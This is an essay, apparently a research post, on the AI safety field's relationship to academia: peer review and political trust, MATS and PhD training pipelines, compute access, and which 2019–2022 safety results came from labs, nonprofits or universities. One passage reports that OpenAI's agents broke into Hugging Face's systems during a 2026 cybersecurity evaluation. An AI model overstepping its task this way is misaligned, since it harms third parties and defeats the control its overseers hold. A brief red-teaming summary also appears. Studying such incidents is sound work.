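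For the work of the Safety Institute itself, NIST turned to the companies. *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Waters, 2024) reported that it signed agreements with the two leading labs in August 2024. The institute's job was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI (NIST, 2024). It could hardly test closed models without their developers' help, and Carnegie Mellon, though it could offer expertise in measurement, had no frontier models to provide.

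The committee wasn't hostile to RAND in general either. Six months before the letter, RAND's chief executive had testified before it as an expert witness (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

### Objections to money and beliefs

Politico ran several stories in late 2023 about EA-funded advisers in Washington. Their targets included RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy-supported group that places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. Effective altruism already had a serious reputation problem by then. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, had been convicted of fraud six weeks before the House letter.

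Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on these stories in a September 2024 letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He demanded documents about RAND's role in the order, which he saw as a plan to censor speech and protect established AI companies. He listed RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy, Jason Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and the former OpenAI board member who worked at RAND. None of his complaints was about peer review. Some of his claims were careless. For example, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

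Being part of a university would probably not have helped here. RAND had already done government work for three-quarters of a century, and that didn't protect it from distrust. A senator who distrusted RAND because of its donors and policy advice would hardly have trusted a university centre with the same donors and advice.

The dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment was about ties and beliefs too. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to a senior post at the Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage its objectivity. The government appointed him the next month. Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how many people objected, or how strongly. But a lack of academic training can't have been the reason, because Christiano has a doctorate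 in computer science from Berkeley and had co-written one of the founding papers on training models from human preferences, published at NeurIPS.

In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the technical agenda of AI safety was too narrow, and that researchers need to study AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office, so the criticism came from people with standing in both universities and government. It was an editorial rather than a study, but it casts doubt on the idea that peer review would have won academics over. Machine learning referees would have judged an alignment paper by how well its experiments worked, and probably wouldn't have asked whether engineers were the right people to define safety.

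| Who objected | Main objection | Would academic peer review have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee members | Weak review, evidence and definitions, and grants without competition | Much of it, but not the point about grants |
| Politico's unnamed policy specialist | EA money and a lack of benchmarks | Possibly the point about benchmarks |
| Ted Cruz | Ties to donors and labs, and support for regulation | No |
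| NIST staff, as VentureBeat reported | Christiano's ties to EA | No |
| Lazar and Nelson | An agenda that left out people and institutions | Only with reviewers from other disciplines |

The House letter is the only one of these cases in which the lack of review is central. The critics are right that the field lost some trust by working outside academia, but these cases support a weaker claim than the one they usually make. Donors caused more of the trouble, and the field would have had the same donors at a university. Some of the hostility was also toward the claim that AI could be catastrophic. People who find that claim absurd, or think it distracts from present harms, would probably still have thought so if they had read it in a good journal.

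### Professors lend their names

Meanwhile, the field was gaining influence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the statement that later appeared in the House letter's footnotes. Its signatories agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many professors. Two of the professors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the research behind modern neural networks.

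The Center for AI Safety wrote the sentence and organized the signing, but most of the credibility came from the professors who signed. Hardly anyone would have reported it if only nonprofit staff had signed. The signatures were strong evidence that the worry had become respectable, but signing didn't mean endorsing any particular piece of research, and a professor could sign and still think most posts on the Alignment Forum were poor.

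It's also unclear how much credit the field deserves for persuading them. Hinton and Bengio both said that the rapid progress of AI systems had changed their minds. Years of argument by people outside universities may have helped, since the case was already worked out when famous scientists went looking for it. Or they might have reached the same view just from using ChatGPT. Their own accounts fit the second explanation better, but people don't always know where they got an idea.

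The International AI Safety Report drew even more on universities. Governments commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as a shared summary of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chaired it, some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The report cites company reports and preprints as well as refereed papers, which alone would have left it with little on the newest models. An asterisk marks references published by AI companies and preprints written mostly by their staff.

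That was a sensible answer to the House committee's worry. Governments considered work done outside universities, with academics in charge of weighing it and a warning where the source had an interest in the result. This also suggests that the field could win this kind of trust without moving into universities, but that it needed respected academics to read the work and say which parts they believed. The arrangement came late, however. In 2018, someone who thought governments should be preparing for advanced AI had no such panel to cite.

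### Hiring and investigating

Governments also hired people from labs and nonprofits. The US chose Christiano. The UK's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, as chief technology officer. The taskforce that became the institute also drew on academics. Its first research director was Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, and David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan its research.

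Hiring is better evidence of trust than a signature, because a government that hires the wrong person bears the consequences. But it doesn't show that officials had assessed anyone's publications. They had little time to find people who understood frontier models, and many of those people had learned the job at OpenAI or DeepMind.

The American institute kept gaining support from politicians who had little reason to care about effective altruism. In May 2025 the House China Committee (2025) announced that its Republican chairman and senior Democrat wanted the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role. They argued that the US needed to understand and predict China's progress in AI. In August 2026, after the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the department. Khanna (2026) used the center's findings about a Chinese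 model, from tests run with its British counterpart, and complained that results were no longer being published. These politicians valued the institute because it could inform them about national security, whatever they thought of its founders.

According to press reports that Khanna cited, the White House dismissed the centre's head, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026. If the reason was politics or the link to Anthropic, more peer-reviewed papers would not have prevented it.

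Later that summer, nonprofits took on perhaps their most demanding public role. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own. *Fortune* described METR and Redwood as independent firms, and the news agency AFP based its headline on METR's count of the agents involved. Journalists were treating the two nonprofits as outsiders who could check OpenAI, whereas ten years earlier Open Philanthropy had needed outside professors to judge MIRI's proofs.

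METR and Redwood had this standing without help from professors, because they knew how to study the behaviour of AI agents and METR had recently shown that it would correct its own published figures. But they needed OpenAI's cooperation, since nobody can reconstruct what a company's agents did without the company's records. They also rely on the labs for continued access to frontier models, which makes their independence easier to question than a professor's.

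## Whether the supply of trained researchers was thinner

Critics say AI safety ended up with too few trained researchers because it developed outside universities. This could mean that fewer people entered the field, that fewer could supervise them, or that entrants had a narrower range of skills. The field could do badly on one of these and well on another, and by 2026 it had far more beginners than people able to teach them.

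### Two ways to learn the work

In the United States, a PhD in computer science takes about five years. A student usually applies to work with a particular professor and spends the first year or two taking courses and joining the group's existing projects. After that she chooses more of her own problems, submits papers to conferences and responds to reviewers' comments. At the end, a committee of academics examines her thesis. By then she has often helped supervise younger students, and she graduates with a degree that employers recognize even if they have never heard of AI safety.

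A computer science PhD costs a prospective student a lot of income, since the average stipend is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. If she expects very powerful AI within five years, she may also think she would graduate too late.

MATS is the largest of the short fellowships, and Ryan Kidd of MATS said in late 2025 that it takes 100 fellows twice a year. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026 that seems to draw on the programme's internal data, describes how MATS chose its fellows for that summer. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened them and scored those who passed. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers.

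Fellows then work on a research project for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Each has a mentor, often from a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit, and a research manager who helps keep the project on track. According to MATS, about three-quarters stay for a paid extension of six to twelve months, so the short route often takes around a year. Fellows leave with a project, a reference from someone safety organizations already know, and sometimes a paper.

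| | PhD | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About five years | 12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months |
| Guidance | Usually one professor | A mentor and a research manager |
| Main products | Several papers and a thesis | A project, sometimes a paper |
| Who values the credential | Employers in any field | Mostly AI safety organizations |

MATS is cheap mainly because it is short. In summer 2026 each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget alone come to $2,250 a week, or $117,000 over a full year. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for Percy Liang and three Stanford students comes to about $111,000 per student per year, even if the whole grant is counted as the cost of training the students. These sums cover different things and are nine years apart, but nothing in them suggests that a week of fellowship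 costs less than a week of doctoral study. MATS's terms for winter 2027 are more generous, with $6,400 a month for living costs and up to $16,000 a month for computing.

The two routes also overlap. In a comment on an outside evaluation of MATS, Kidd said the programme tries to speed up people already entering the field more than to convert newcomers. He wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors, who pass on unwritten knowledge. Many fellows have therefore already learned a good deal at a university, and some go back to one. MATS has also planned a residency of one to two years, which would make its training closer in length to a degree.

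### How many people came in

The field was small in the years under dispute. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022, and non-technical work such as policy had another 100. His estimates for 2025 were 600 and 500, respectively.

McAleese started from a spreadsheet of organizations known to work on the subject and agreed to add some he had missed after a reader named them. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from better searching. A list of organizations can also easily miss a professor and two students studying safety in an ordinary computer science department, so the totals probably understate what universities contributed.

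Far more people are now in training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. That is at least three times the technical workforce McAleese counted a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many still leave places empty.

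Transformer reported in December 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold over three years. This is good evidence that people want to enter the field, but much weaker evidence of how many researchers it trained. MATS admitted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. If applications rose twentyfold over the same period, admissions rose only two- or threefold. The same person may also apply to several programmes, or to MATS more than once.

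Some of the people MATS rejects may be as good as those it accepts. According to the unsigned analysis, application materials explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A timed coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, so the fellows did not visibly improve as competition increased, although mentors may have raised their standards.

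MATS says that about 80% of the fellows who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety and 10% have founded organizations or teams in the field, but "working on AI safety" is a loose category. In a retrospective on 36 fellows who stayed for an extension in 2024, MATS reported that 61% worked on safety full-time within five months of finishing. A third were doing independent research and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organizations. Another 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found work.

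A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 responses, mostly from people who were doing well. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A PhD also provides connections and strengthens a CV, so these answers are no reason to dismiss MATS. But a programme can place people well partly because employers trust it, without teaching them very much in 12 weeks.

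The 80% figure can't hold for every fellowship either. If 80% of even 2,000 fellows found full-time work on AI safety in 2026, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, when McAleese had counted only 1,100 in total. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns against applying MATS's success rate to shorter or remote programmes. The critics' claim about entrants fits 2019 much better than 2026, because the field no longer lacks beginners. What happens to these beginners depends heavily on whether anyone has time to supervise them.

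### Who could supervise them

Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that universities had a much better spread of senior researchers, while EA-linked safety work seemed short of people able to guide and train juniors. He mentioned a mailing list for people interested in AI safety that had 400 members in 2020, almost all of them junior.

Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, replied that senior academics might not have anything useful to say about how to do safety research. His impression was that most people doing such research at universities had advisers whose thoughts on long-term alignment weren't very smart. Another reader basically agreed with his reply.

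Leech thought the disagreement might really be about how well general research skills carry over to alignment, and said he had assumed they carry over fairly well. A supervisor teaches a student both to choose a problem and to work on it properly, for example by noticing when an experiment has no control or a proof skips a step. A professor who thinks alignment is nonsense would be a bad guide to which problems matter, but might be excellent at teaching students how to work on them. Open Philanthropy's advisers made a similar point about MIRI in 2016, guessing that a supervised graduate student would have got much further than its researchers had.

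One rough test is where people who went on to lead well-known safety teams had learned to do research.

| Leader | Team | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Australian National University, theory of reinforcement learning |
| Rohin Shah | AGI safety at Google DeepMind | Berkeley, alignment |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute | Stanford, computer simulation |
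| Jacob Hilton | Alignment Research Center | Leeds, pure mathematics |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | Berkeley, alignment |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Berkeley, machine learning safety |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability at Anthropic | None |
| Neel Nanda | Interpretability at Google DeepMind | None |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | None |
| Beth Barnes | METR | None |

Six of the ten have doctorates. Shah and Gleave both studied at CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, so universities could train leaders in AI safety itself when a supervisor took it seriously. Irving and Hilton wrote theses unrelated to alignment, which supports Leech's view that research skills carry over. The four without doctorates learned on the job, which supports Shlegeris's view. Nanda, for instance, worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading his own team.

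The list is short and includes only people who succeeded. Nobody knows how many equally able PhD students never became leaders, or how many people failed while trying to teach themselves. MATS is also too young to have produced many heads of large teams, though one alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. Still, many of the field's supervisors continued to come from universities after its researchers had largely stopped working there.

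Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for some of that training. Its AI Fellowship supported about 40 PhD students in machine learning, in five classes between 2018 and 2022. Hendrycks was one of them, as was Ethan Perez, who went on to lead a team at Anthropic and mentor many MATS fellows. Others, such as Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, had little to do with safety. MATS trained more than ten times as many people in its first four years, but a PhD can prepare a student to supervise others, which 12 weeks of training rarely does. The fellowship took its last class in 2022, and students who might have joined in 2023 would be finishing about now, when the field badly needs people with their experience.

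In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and many described a shortage of trained researchers. Even when an organization has money, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organizations therefore want people who need hardly any supervision, the kind a short fellowship is least likely to produce. Some interviewees thought three-month projects were too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

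The interviewees also gave little weight to professors' references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted a recommendation from a safety researcher whose judgement they knew. That makes sense for an organization that a bad hire could seriously harm, but it puts good students at a disadvantage if their professors have no contacts in the field. The shortage of supervisors therefore helps to keep the community closed.

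MATS chose whom to interview, and an organization that trains researchers has an interest in hearing that the field is short of them. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and some large organizations told him that headcount rules limited them more than a lack of supervisors did. MATS also now has more volunteer mentors than it accepts. It took everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. Presumably far fewer people can set a research agenda and manage a team than are willing to mentor someone for a few hours a week.

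The field might ease the shortage by splitting supervision between a mentor and a manager. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also reports that research managers are hard to find, but argues that a good one needn't be a great researcher, since experience managing projects or coaching executives can be enough. MATS already gives each fellow both a mentor and a manager. A professor has to do both jobs, and universities seldom choose professors for their skill at managing people.

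AI may make senior people even more valuable. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, the fellowships have expanded fastest at the junior level, where demand is about to fall.

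### What range of skills they had

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely study people directly, for instance by testing whether relying on a chatbot makes its users worse at a task. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, and most had a PhD or were doing one.

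Survey respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time scored highest, averaging 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI, then lost a major grant and couldn't run it. Researchers would face these obstacles under any employer.

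Training mattered too. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than colleagues who study AI's social effects, and were less sure how to carry out research on people. Bo and colleagues call AI safety fellowships an effective way to train junior researchers but say the programs "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity". They recommend adding tracks for research on people. They make this criticism only in passing, though, and didn't compare what fellowships and universities teach.

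Their interviews give little reason to think that universities are broader. The discouraged junior researchers they describe were university students, and some had advisers who opposed work with human subjects. One student planned to slip the topics they cared about into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A student who depends on one professor for five years may have less freedom to take up a new method than a fellow who can find another mentor in three months.

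One clear advantage of universities is that they have ethics boards to approve experiments on people. Several interviewees said that the lack of such boards held back this work at nonprofits and companies. A policy manager at one nonprofit got around this by paying for fellowships for university students. Leaving universities probably made this kind of research harder, but a nonprofit could get much of the benefit back by working with a university.

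In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Chris Clay (2025) argues that the field trains too many researchers and neglects people who could run organizations, work in government or talk to the public. This is hard to reconcile with a thin supply of researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants.

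Clay thinks this also puts the wrong people in other jobs. A research fellowship lets people prove their commitment to the cause, so employers favour its alumni even for management or advocacy jobs, which may not depend on research talent. Someone who just misses the standard for a fellowship might have been outstanding in government, but may conclude that the field has no place for them.

Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and claimed only low to medium confidence in most of his points. He relied partly on a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism as a whole, who may not want the same skills as AI safety organizations. He may also have defined research broadly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, many more than his three, although some may have started after he wrote.

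The best objection came from a commenter who had done a lot of hiring. Clay had imagined two candidates for a management job, a former MATS fellow and an experienced manager with an MBA who had discovered AI safety mid-career. The commenter would pick the fellow, because a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, while the manager probably couldn't learn enough technical material to decide which projects to back. A mathematician who had taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an EA organization agreed, and said all the students had dropped out.

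McAleese's estimates also suggest the imbalance was shrinking. Between 2022 and 2025 the non-technical workforce grew fivefold while the technical workforce doubled. In 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. If Clay is right about the fellowships, sending the same people through PhD programmes would have made little difference, because those programmes also select and train researchers.

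## What labs, nonprofits and universities each produced in 2019–2022

Even if all the complaints about review, trust and training are right, building the field outside universities could still have been the right choice, provided that labs and nonprofits got results universities couldn't have. Defenders usually argue that the important safety questions of these years required large language models, and that only companies had them.

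Researchers need different kinds of access to a model depending on their work. Some only need to send it questions and read the answers. Others study what happens inside it and need its weights, or parameters, which are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers who want to change its behaviour usually have to train it further, which takes a lot of computing and often a team of people to rate its answers. A company can let outsiders question a model without releasing its weights.

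### What outsiders could use, and when

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It also shared the unreleased full model with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied problems such as disinformation and bias. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Academics outside those groups therefore waited about nine months to examine it.

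Outside researchers never got access to the weights of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI instead offered an interface through which approved users could send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that it needed the revenue, that few organizations could afford to run such large models, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the interface. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic programme. OpenAI admitted very few at first and gave priority to research on fairness and representation, so professors who wanted to study alignment had lower priority. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

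Meanwhile, volunteers were building open substitutes. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 publicly. Its six-billion-parameter GPT-J took about five weeks to train and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). The group trained its next model on 96 GPUs (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022), while Meta used 992 for the largest of its OPT models (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Hundreds of researchers then collaborated on BLOOM, which they trained for three and a half months on a supercomputer funded by the French government (*BLOOM*, 2022).

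| Date | Model | Parameters | What outside researchers could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Weights, in four stages |
| Jun 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Answers, for approved users |
| Jun 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion | Weights |
| Nov 2021 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Answers, without a waiting list |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | Weights |
| May 2022 | OPT | Up to 175 billion | Weights up to 66 billion, and the largest on request |
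| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | 176 billion | Weights |

The claim that only companies had large models is roughly true from June 2020 to May 2022, when academics couldn't examine the weights of any model the size of GPT-3. It's false for most of 2019 and less true from mid-2022, although by then some companies had models with more than 500 billion parameters.

Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, but some company employees reported having little more access to those models than academics had.

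EleutherAI gave perhaps the clearest statement of the defenders' premise that some important safety research requires large models. It argued that certain abilities appear only at scale and that interpretability researchers need the weights. But it took this as a reason to release models publicly, so that researchers with few resources could study them too. Defenders who think safety researchers had to join companies must also assume that nobody else could have supplied the models, and EleutherAI's volunteers had already supplied some using donated computing.

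### The compute divide

Universities fell far behind in building large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable machine-learning models. It excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, since including them would have favoured companies. It counted a model as large-scale if its training used more computing than three-quarters of models from the same period. University teams built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Companies working alone built about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

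Besiroglu and colleagues also studied about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in 25 areas of machine learning. When abstracts in an area used words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" 10% more often, the share of papers by university-only teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76%. This is a correlation, and companies may have moved into these areas because they were profitable and brought their computers with them.

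The study covers machine learning as a whole, and people can do good safety research without building a notable model. Universities had mostly lost the ability to build the largest models, and academics adapted partly by studying models that companies chose to release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, for instance, and the number of NeurIPS papers about it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

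The same data support the critics on one point. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, university-only teams published their code about 81% of the time. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that company-only teams did so roughly half the time, a rate about 32 percentage points lower. Outsiders would therefore have found it harder to check the labs' work, even when it went through peer review.

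### Where scale mattered

The most influential safety research from the labs was on RLHF, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had used it on simulated robots and video games in 2017. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used it to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. They said they did this partly because of longer-term worries about AI systems that don't do what people want.

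They first trained a model to imitate summaries that people had written. Contractors then compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they would prefer. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score for summary *y* of post *x*, and the contractor preferred *y*₁ to *y*₀, then training tries to minimize

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₀))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred summary a much higher score. Finally, the team trained the summarizer to maximize

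*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π is the probability that the summarizer writes *y*, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The last term penalizes the summarizer for drifting too far from the original model. Without it, the summarizer might learn to produce strange text that is unlike anything the reward model was trained on but happens to get a high score.

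People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did better than the small one, and people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues controlled for summary length.

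This supports the access argument less than it seems to. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is smaller than GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the final stage of training for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to eight GPUs running for 40 days, which some universities could have managed. Böhm and colleagues, a mostly academic team, had trained a summarizer on human ratings in 2019. That team had ratings for 2,500 summaries, while OpenAI collected more than 64,000 comparisons and supervised its contractors closely. OpenAI's advantage was largely that it had money for labour and was willing to spend it on this problem.

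In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

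OpenAI had customers, which universities lacked, and most of the prompts came from people using its interface. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the models trained on the academic collections to that baseline only 27% and 30% of the time. The test favoured InstructGPT, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. But a university team in 2021 would probably have used the academic collections, and would have learned less about what people want from a language model.

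Anthropic's research gives the best evidence that scale itself mattered. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues tested simple ways to make models with up to 52 billion parameters "helpful, honest, and harmless", such as putting sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each request. These methods helped larger models more and didn't damage their other abilities. The following April, Bai and other Anthropic researchers found that RLHF made small models worse at many standard tests but improved 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on some of them. Researchers who had only small models might easily have concluded that making a model safer makes it less capable.

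Red-teaming also produced a finding that nobody could have made with GPT-2. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attempts by people to get harmful answers from models of three sizes. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other kinds showed no such trend.

University researchers could sometimes study the effects of scale through the interface. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), whose authors included researchers at New York University, tested whether GPT-3 could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The two smallest versions succeeded about 1% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.7% and the largest 38.5%. The test required only GPT-3's answers, not its weights. A team limited to GPT-J would probably have thought the idea hardly worked.

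### Results that needed little scale

Some of Anthropic's most admired work used models small enough for a student project. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues analyzed simplified language models with no more than two layers. They found components they named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Olsson and colleagues later looked for induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but their strongest evidence came from small models.

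Redwood Research's best-known interpretability result also came from a small model. In late 2022 Wang and colleagues, from Redwood and Berkeley, worked out how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They studied the version with 124 million parameters, which had been public since February 2019, so access to models can't explain why this work happened at a nonprofit. Redwood wanted to do it and had the people and money, while few professors were interested.

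Several university results needed no language model. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues at Berkeley trained one simulated robot, the attacker, to beat another, the victim, at simple physical games. The attacker often fell over or thrashed about, and the victim reacted so badly that it lost. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as long as the victim. When the researchers stopped the victim from seeing what the attacker was doing, the victim played much better. This showed that a skilled system can have serious weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find.

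Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skillfully but ran past it to the end of the level. The idea came largely from a 2019 MIRI-supported paper on learned optimization that contained no experiments. The team had members at Cambridge, Tübingen and Edinburgh, and the paper's final author list included Krueger and a DeepMind researcher.

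Other academics used the open models. Meng, Bau and colleagues, at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, studied where GPT-2 and GPT-J store facts. They gave the model a sentence about the Space Needle, for example, and scrambled its internal representation of the name so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the name had the most effect. The team could then change a fact by editing the weights in those layers.

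Burns, Ye and colleagues, at Berkeley and Peking University, tried to find out what a model "knows" without relying on what it says. They turned each question into one statement that answers it yes and another that answers it no, and trained a small probe on the model's activations to give each statement a probability. The probe never saw the correct answers. It learned by minimizing

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]²

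The first part of the probe's training objective makes the two probabilities add up to about 1, since one statement is true and the other false. The second stops the probe from giving each statement a probability of one half. Across six models, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. This problem also came from a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which had published a long report a year earlier on getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

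Universities also built tests. Hendrycks and colleagues made ETHICS, which tests models' moral judgments, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects such as law and medicine. The largest GPT-3 model got 44% on MMLU, while smaller versions did little better than guessing, so researchers would have learned little from the test without access to a large model. Having access to only one family of large models also misled Hendrycks and colleagues, who thought that showing a model example questions didn't help on MMLU. Black and colleagues later found that this was peculiar to GPT-3, since examples helped the open models considerably.

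TruthfulQA, by OpenAI's Jacob Hilton and two researchers connected with Oxford, contains 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. Some of this trend arose because the team dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, but the open models showed it too. Black and colleagues listed TruthfulQA and Meng's work on facts among the papers that earlier public releases had made possible.

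### Whether the labs were faster

| Work | Where its authors worked | Preprint | Peer-reviewed venue | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries from human feedback | OpenAI | Sep 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | 3 |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | Mar 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | 9 |
| Anthropic's two assistant papers | Anthropic | Dec 2021, Apr 2022 | None | – |
| Red-teaming | Anthropic | Aug 2022 | None | – |
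| Transformer circuits | Anthropic | Dec 2021 (own website) | None | – |
| GPT-2's choice of names | Redwood, Berkeley | Nov 2022 | ICLR 2023 | 6 |
| Adversarial policies | Berkeley | May 2019 | ICLR 2020 | 11 |
| ETHICS | Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia, Microsoft | Aug 2020 | ICLR 2021 | 9 |
| MMLU | Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia, Illinois | Sep 2020 | ICLR 2021 | 8 |
| TruthfulQA | Oxford, OpenAI | Sep 2021 | ACL 2022 | 8 |
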